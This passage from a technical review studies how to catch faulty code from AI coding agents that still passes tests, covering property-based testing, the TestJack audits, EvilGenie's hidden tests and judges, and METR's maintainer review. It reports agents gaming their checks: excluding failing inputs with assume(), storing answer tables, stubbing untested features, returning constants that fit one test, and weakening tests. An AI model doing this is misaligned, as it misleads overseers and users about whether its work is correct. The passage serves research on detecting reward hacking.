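The researchers read and reproduced each bug before reporting it. Of 30 unfiltered failures they sampled from the agent's tests, only 9 were real bugs. The sample is small, but it suggests that many failing properties misstate what the program should do. Used as training rewards, these properties would penalize correct code unless someone first checked them against a reference solution.

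#### Where the generators fail

These studies show how many reported bugs are real but not how many bugs the agents missed. Jing and colleagues measured the misses by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. They chose bugs that the libraries' own tests didn't catch and that ordinary random inputs almost never trigger. Each agent had to work out from the documentation what the library should do.

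When prompted to write property-based tests, the models found between 42% and 83% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% with this prompt but only 39% with a general request to write a failing test, because it usually stopped after exposing one bug. Grok 4.1 Fast did worse with the property-based prompt, falling from 50% to 42%. Shukla and colleagues later reached 88% on the same bugs with Claude Opus 5 and a different prompt. Since Jing and colleagues selected bugs that a property can catch, these figures don't measure what share of ordinary bugs properties would find.

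Jing and colleagues also examined a sample of the failures. In 31% of the property-test failures, the agent had used Hypothesis's `assume()` function, which discards inputs that don't meet a condition, to exclude the inputs that trigger the bug. In another 31%, the generator's range was too narrow.

The same mistake can hide a partial implementation if the agent writes both the code and the tests. Suppose an agent writes the sha256-only `verify` and then sees its own acceptance test fail on sha512. Adding this line at the top of the test makes it pass:

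```python
assume(algorithm == "sha256")
```

The test still looks general, and Hypothesis still runs 100 inputs. Naziri and colleagues describe a similar case in PyTorch, a machine learning library. An agent found and reported a failure in the function `ifftshift`, but the final version of its test no longer generates the inputs that trigger it. The researchers recommend reading an agent's reports as well as its tests.

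Tests that discard inputs can also miss programs that wrongly reject valid input. For example, two of the tests Naziri and colleagues describe discard any query that PostgreSQL rejects and any program that Clang fails to compile. Hypothesis gives an error if it has to discard nearly everything, which would expose a program that rejects all input, but a program that rejects only one unusual kind of valid query would pass.

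#### Properties and examples together

*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared property-based tests with ordinary tests. It used 16 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and chose problems whose official solutions contain faults that the original tests miss. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of test for each problem. The tests were run on the official solutions, so the study did not cover code submitted by an agent.

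The property-based tests and the ordinary tests each exposed 11 of the 16 faulty solutions, and together they exposed 13. A sample of 16 is too small to show that combining them reliably helps, but individual cases show why it might. One function chooses between two values depending on whether a number is prime, and chooses wrongly for zero and negative numbers. The property-based tests used only numbers from 1 upwards, while the ordinary tests tried 0, −1 and −7. Another function replaces spaces with underscores and mishandles two spaces at the end of a string, a case the generator never produced.

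The property-based tests did better than the ordinary tests on a slow Fibonacci function. They used inputs up to 100, which made the function time out, whereas the ordinary tests stopped at 35. But the property shown for this function requires only that the result isn't negative, so a stub that returns 0 would pass it quickly.

The researchers also removed 7 of 146 property tests and 48 of 468 ordinary tests because the tests themselves were wrong. Properties may be easier to get right because the model doesn't have to work out an exact answer. An automatic reward would need a way to find and remove wrong tests without human review.

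### Testing code that agents wrote

Shukla and colleagues come closest to testing agents' submissions. They compared two ways of finding properties in 25 web applications that coding agents had built from written product requirements. One agent read only the code. The other wrote rules from the requirements before reading the code, then used the code to find inputs that might break those rules. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 5.

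| | Rules from the requirements first | Rules from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Property tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Candidate bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this method alone | 56 | 43 |

Both methods found another 70 bugs, for a total of 169. The requirements-first agent mostly found bugs in what the application does for its users. In one photo-sharing application, anyone should be able to follow a public account immediately. This didn't work if the person had asked to follow the account while it was still private, because the old request stayed pending. The agent that read only the code was better at finding crashes on malformed input, such as a quantity that isn't a number.

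How an agent derives its properties matters most for partial implementations. An agent that derives them from the sha256-only `verify` would conclude that the function should accept valid sha256 signatures and reject others, which it does. Only the specification shows that sha512 is missing, although the unused `algorithm` argument might make a careful agent suspicious.

Shukla and colleagues describe a case where relying on the code alone led to the wrong repair. A chat application should let members with permission remove anyone who doesn't outrank them. The server followed this rule for members of equal rank, but the code that decides whether to show the remove button didn't. Two agents, one with the requirements and one without, both noticed the mismatch. The agent without the requirements proposed changing the server to match the button, which would have passed its test but broken a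 correct feature.

A third run of Claude Opus 5 decided which failing tests pointed to real bugs. The researchers checked only 25 of the 169 themselves and agreed with the model every time, but the total is still an estimate. The applications also came with detailed requirements, whereas a training task with only a few words of instructions would give the agent little to derive rules from.

### Properties as a training reward

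Few published projects seem to have used properties in a model's training reward. One of them, *Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026), trained a 32-billion-parameter model to use 12 software libraries released after its training data ended. Nobody had written tests for the tasks, so the reward came from running the code and from properties generated automatically from the libraries' type signatures, which state what kinds of value each function takes and returns.

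A type signature specifies very little of what a function should do. The signature of `verify` requires a result of True or False, so `return True` satisfies it. Kadam's model solved 61.4% of test tasks on the first attempt, compared with 52.7% for ordinary GRPO. That comparison tests a method for building programs out of reusable patterns, so it doesn't show what the properties contributed or how many wrong programs satisfied them.

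Others use properties while a model writes code instead of during training. He and colleagues (2025) had one model write a program and another write properties from the task description, then fed the failures back to the first model. According to Tanaka and colleagues, this approach solved 23% to 37% more problems on the first attempt than methods based on ordinary tests.

Properties could make a better training reward than fixed tests because they can be checked on fresh inputs for every attempt. Suppose a program is wrong on 1% of inputs and each attempt is tested on 100 fresh inputs. The program passes 37% of the time, while a correct one always passes. In the earlier worked example, training multiplied the probability of every passing program by 10. The faulty program's probability would now grow by a factor of about 4.3 per round on average, compared with 10 for a correct program. A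 fixed suite that missed the fault would reward both equally. Fresh inputs also defeat a stored table of expected answers, like the one the agent built for *SpecBench*'s C compiler task.

Testing on many inputs works only if the program must satisfy the rule on every input to earn any reward. If the reward were the share of inputs that pass, a program that fails on 1% of inputs would score 0.99, almost as much as a correct one. More inputs don't help against a program that satisfies the rule everywhere, such as a `compress` that returns its input.

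## How much passing code is found wrong when each submission is audited?

Whoever writes tests, mutants or properties in advance has to guess how the code might go wrong. Some faults are hard to guess because they come from a choice that only one programmer made. Suppose an agent decides to make `verify` faster by storing its answers:

```python
# signing.py
import hmac

_answers = {}

def verify(message, signature, key, algorithm="sha256"):
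    if (message, signature) not in _answers:
        expected = hmac.new(key, message, digestmod=algorithm).hexdigest()
        _answers[message, signature] = hmac.compare_digest(expected, signature)
    return _answers[message, signature]
```

This version passes the three-test suite that had a perfect mutation score, both property-based tests, and a test that uses a signature made with the wrong key. But it caches each result by message and signature, without the key. If the key leaks and the two sides replace it, the service will keep accepting any payment instruction it accepted before the change. To catch this, a test has to check the same message and signature with two different keys, and few people would think of that without seeing the code.

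An audit reads the submission first and then decides what to test.

### How *TestJack* audits one submission

*TestJack* audits submissions that have already passed their benchmark's official tests. For each one, an agent running GPT-5.5 works through these steps in the benchmark's own test environment:

1. It builds three copies of the project: one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one with no changes. The unchanged copy shows which official tests pass without any work.
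2. It splits the task description into small requirements. For each one, it records whether the official tests cover it and whether the submission meets it.
3. It finds branches in the submission's new code that the official tests never run. The `verify` that stores its answers has one. No test repeats a message and signature, so the code never skips the calculation, even though line coverage is 100%.
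4. It looks for known tricks, such as hard-coded expected values, special treatment of the tested inputs, or code that detects when a test is running. One detector looks for stubs behind a tested surface, where the functions that the tests call work and the rest are missing or empty. To find them, the agent lists every function, option and behaviour that the task names and tries each one.
5. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must fail on the submission and pass on the reference solution.

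*TestJack* calls such a test a witness. For the `verify` above, it could be:

```python
def test_old_signature_fails_after_key_change():
    message = b"pay Ann 10"
    signature = hmac.new(b"old key", message, digestmod="sha256").hexdigest()
    assert signing.verify(message, signature, b"old key")
    assert not signing.verify(message, signature, b"new key")
```

A witness shows only that the submission and the reference solution behave differently, and the difference may be harmless. A second agent therefore checks whether the task description requires the tested behaviour. It is not allowed to use the reference solution to decide this. If at least one witness passes this check, *TestJack* counts the submission as refuted.

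### One passing submission in three

The researchers audited 4,487 passing submissions from Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks and refuted 1,545 of them.

| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Refuted | Share refuted | Tasks solved, before and after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
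| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the refutations, so the overall figure mostly reflects that benchmark. It has the second-highest rate in the table despite its handwritten tests. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks, and every submission on the two SWE-bench benchmarks came from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

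Refuted submissions include honest mistakes. The auditing agent also labels each submission, with one label for code that implements only the tested part of the task and another for deliberate reward hacks. It is instructed to choose the milder label when it is unsure. The paper describes individual cases but doesn't publish counts of these labels, which would show how much passing code is partial and how much is fake.

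One of these cases, from SWE-bench Pro, is a clear partial implementation. The task was to make Navidrome, a music server, keep track of the image files for each album. This required collecting the file names, adding a column to the database, storing the names there and rescanning the user's music. The official evaluation ran a single test, which checked that the program collects the names. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that part and added the new field to the program's album record, but never created the database column. The official test ran only 6.7% of the lines the submission added. Tests already in the project failed with an error about the missing column, but the benchmark didn't run them.

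Another submission by GPT-5.6 Sol had a small placeholder inside real code. The task concerned Open Library, a book catalogue, and what should happen when moving a user's notes would overwrite other notes. The function had to keep the conflicting notes, move the rest and report how many it couldn't move. The official test had one conflicting note and nothing else. The submission cancelled the whole operation at the first conflict and always reported one failure:

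| Notes to move | Correct result | The submission's result |
|---|---|---|
| One, which conflicts | 0 moved, 1 failed | 0 moved, 1 failed |
| Two, and both conflict | 0 moved, 2 failed | 0 moved, 1 failed |
| Two, and one conflicts | 1 moved, 1 failed | 0 moved, 1 failed |

*TestJack* classifies this case as reward hacking but makes no claim about what the model intended. The task description refers to recording "one failure", so the constant could come from a misreading. In Beck's terms, the official test needed a second example to rule out the constant.

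### What the audit can get wrong

*TestJack* also has a version that needs fewer audits because it shares tests between submissions. An agent first writes extra tests from the task description and the official tests. Then, three times for each task, the system picks a passing submission at random, audits it fully, and runs any witness it finds on that task's other submissions.

On one DeepSWE task, agents had to write a cookie store for httpx, a Python library for web requests. The extra tests refuted 11 of the 42 passing submissions, and the witnesses from three audits refuted 13 more. One audited submission copied cookies with a function that has no setting for "send only over an encrypted connection", so copied cookies lost that protection. The official tests checked copying and protected cookies, but never copied a protected cookie.

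The cheaper version cost $4,037 on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, or about $1.40 per passing submission, compared with about $9 for the full audit. The researchers also ran SWE-ABS, the mutation-based system, on the same three benchmarks. The table compares the cheaper version and SWE-ABS with the full audit.

| Method | Submissions refuted, out of 2,931 | Share of the full audit's refutations recovered | Share of its own refutations that the full audit shares |
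|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 1,265 (43.2%) | | |
| Cheaper version | 1,863 (63.6%) | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| SWE-ABS | 248 (8.5%) | 9.9% | 50.4% |

The paper presents this as evidence that auditing submissions finds far more wrong submissions than strengthening the tests in advance. The cheaper version recovers about 7.3 times as many of the full audit's refutations as SWE-ABS, but it also rejects about 7.5 times as many submissions. Rejecting 63.6% of the submissions at random would, on average, recover 63.6% of the refutations, and 43.2% of the rejections would match the full audit. Both the cheaper version and SWE-ABS are only moderately better than random rejection.

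The two versions of *TestJack* therefore often disagree about which submissions are wrong. Both refuted the same 916 or so submissions (31%), and at least one refuted about 2,210 (75%). The full audit may miss many real faults because it stops after three rounds of searching. The shared tests may reject good code because no agent rechecks whether a witness is fair to each new submission. Nobody compared either version with human judgements, so the paper's precision figures measure only agreement between automated methods.

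#### Unstated requirements

The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to task descriptions that leave some behavior undefined. In one DeepSWE task, a program had to report whether a scrolling text window is following the newest entries. The description didn't define this for a window with automatic scrolling turned off. The reference solution reports False for a new, empty window of that kind, while all 30 passing submissions reported True. A witness would refute all 30, although True is just as sensible an answer.

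*TestJack* requires every submission to meet the requirements stated in the task description. It also enforces an implied requirement unless more than half of the models skip it. A model counts as skipping a requirement if most of its passing submissions for that task fail the corresponding test.

Suppose the description of `verify` never mentions other hash algorithms, but the function has an `algorithm` argument. If one model in six ignores the argument, the rule counts that model's sha256-only submissions as wrong. If four in six ignore it, the rule attributes the failure to the description and counts none of their submissions as wrong, even though the code is the same. Models may also skip a clear requirement because their training never rewarded untested behaviour, as the researchers acknowledge. If enough models do this, the rule would miss a habit that an audit should find.

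By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have unclear descriptions. The cheaper version's 1,863 refutations may still include some that depend on these tasks.

#### Errors in the reference solution and in the other direction

*TestJack* discards any test that the reference solution fails, so it can't detect a fault that the submission shares with the reference. For example, the reference `verify` crashes on a signature containing "é", and *TestJack* would miss the same crash in a submission. It also can't audit ordinary work, which has no reference solution.

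Because the audit covers only submissions that passed, its corrections can only lower a score. Some official tests reject correct code, and the "after" figures still count those submissions as failures. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because their authors wanted to check one particular change, not every valid solution.

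Evidence is mixed on whether checks more often accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checks of several agent benchmarks by running deliberately wrong and correct answers through them, and found mostly checks that were too lenient. In τ²-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, part of the check compares the final database with the expected one. An agent that did nothing passed this comparison on 24 of 146 tasks, just as `return []` passes when the right answer is an empty list. On another 33 tasks, the check rejected doing nothing but accepted a nearly right answer.

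*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), by contrast, found 28 defects while building its own tests. Of these, 24 made the tests reject correct work and only 2 made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. Benchmark builders notice a test that fails a good program more readily than one that passes a bad program, which may partly explain the imbalance.

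### When people check the differences

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, also compared submissions with reference solutions but had people judge whether the submissions were correct. The study covered 877 passing patches that three agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified.

The first check was to run all of each project's own tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, which is how the Navidrome submission passed on SWE-bench Pro. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed at least one other test that the reference solution passed. This problem is easy to fix because the tests already exist.

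Wang and colleagues then used their tool, PatchDiff, to have a small model, GPT-4o-mini, write tests that pass on either the agent's patch or the reference solution and fail on the other. It found differences in 29.6% of the patches. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour that differed.

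They estimate from this sample that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, and that these patches raise the agents' average score by a little over 6 points. The estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of those patches were wrong, the share would be at least 28%.

The undecided cases are also a reason for caution about *TestJack*. Two people who had the issue, the code and a failing test couldn't settle two thirds of the disputes. The task of *TestJack*'s reviewing agent is easier because its tests start from the task description, and it can also mark a test as questionable. But an automatic reviewer that reaches a verdict on most cases may be giving verdicts that the task descriptions don't support.

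Only 6 of the 22 wrong patches in this sample were partial implementations that left some of the issue unfixed. Another 11 fixed the issue but broke something else. In one example, the symbolic mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates for ordinary points when a setting called `evaluate` was off. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off, so SymPy then accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. GenProg's patches often did the same thing.

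### Hidden tests or a judge that reads the code?

An audit with witnesses takes a lot of work and needs a reference solution. Hidden tests, or a language model that reads the code, can detect bad code with less work. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared these two methods on 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

Each agent could read and edit everything in its folder, including the problem, a file of test cases and the script that ran them, which made cheating easy. The researchers held back a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem. They tested Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. People then reviewed the submissions that any detector had flagged.

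Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, and three used a "heuristic", a shortcut that works on many test cases but doesn't solve the problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case.

The hidden tests also missed some bad code, since three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every visible and hidden test. One example of such a shortcut in the paper is a program that solved the problem properly for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most large test cases "likely have answer 0".

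The judge saw only the problem and the final code, not the tests. On the problems with clear instructions, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known hacks, while GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors. But the submissions included only about a dozen reward hacks. Apart from spot checks, people read only the submissions that some detector had flagged, so a hack that no detector flagged would not count as a miss.

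As the judge, GPT-5 did worse on nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions, where it had two false alarms and two misses. In both misses, the agent had written wrong code to match a wrong test, and GPT-5 couldn't see the test.

Contest solutions are also short. Gabor and colleagues report that the judges in *ImpossibleBench* did much worse on SWE-bench tasks, where the code is spread over a large project. A judge could immediately spot `return True` and probably an unused `algorithm` argument. It would have more trouble noticing that a change to one of several hundred files had left a database column missing.

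#### Why *SpecBench* reached a different conclusion

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added little to the judge, while *SpecBench* relies on hidden tests and found large gaps. The two projects chose their hidden tests differently. *EvilGenie* drew them at random from the same suite as the visible ones, so they catch a program that has memorised the visible answers but not errors that the full suite misses. If all ten tests in a suite for `verify` use valid sha256 signatures, `return True` passes them all, even if three are hidden. *SpecBench*'s hidden tests check combinations of features, which its visible tests don't.

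The projects also count different things. *EvilGenie* looks for cheating, so an honest program that misses an edge case is a false alarm there, but the same program adds to *SpecBench*'s gap. *SpecBench*'s tasks also leave more room for unconnected features than contest problems do.

SWE-bench already hides its tests from the agents, and the audits still found wrong patches among those that passed.

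#### Looking for hollow work directly

*TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on one large programming framework, uses Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as judges. They read every run and look for empty or cosmetic patches, weakened tests, new tests that pass whatever the code does, and new tests that never call the function they are meant to test. For five of the seven agents, the judges found such behaviour in at most 1.5% of runs.

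The two exceptions were Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1. *TensorBench* has no independent hidden tests, so an empty patch can pass, and it describes these two agents' pass rates as loose upper bounds on how many tasks they completed.

The 1.5% for most of the agents is far below *TestJack*'s 34.4%. The benchmarks and questions differ, and a judge can miss subtler cases. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the wrong code that passes from current agents is real code that is incomplete or mistaken, and only a small part is hollow.

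### Would a maintainer accept it?

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches as they would in real projects. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the patches, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

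The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR uses that rate as its baseline. Its figures imply that the maintainers would have merged about 37% of the models' passing patches, or about 55% of the human rate, which is why METR says roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

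Because the baseline comes from only 47 human patches, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap is still too large for the baseline to explain all of it.

A rejected patch isn't necessarily wrong code. Maintainers could reject a patch for failing to fix the issue, for breaking other code, or for poor quality, such as ignoring the project's style. GPT-5 did much worse on quality than the Claude models. Style has nothing to do with stubs, so METR's figure isn't a false-positive rate. The table lists it with the other results for SWE-bench Verified.

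| Method | Whose patches | Passing patches that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| *TestJack*'s full audit | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6% |
| All of the projects' own tests (Wang and colleagues) | Three earlier agents | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff with human review (Wang and colleagues) | The same three agents | about 11% |
| SWE-ABS | 30 leading agents of 2025 | 15.2% to 19.8% |
| Maintainers' review (METR) | Five models of 2024 and 2025 | about 45% not mergeable, relative to human patches |

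The agents differ from row to row, so some of the spread may come from newer models writing better patches. *TestJack*'s low rate also comes from a single model, and its full audit may miss faults.

The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. But each model had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models are unable to write acceptable patches.
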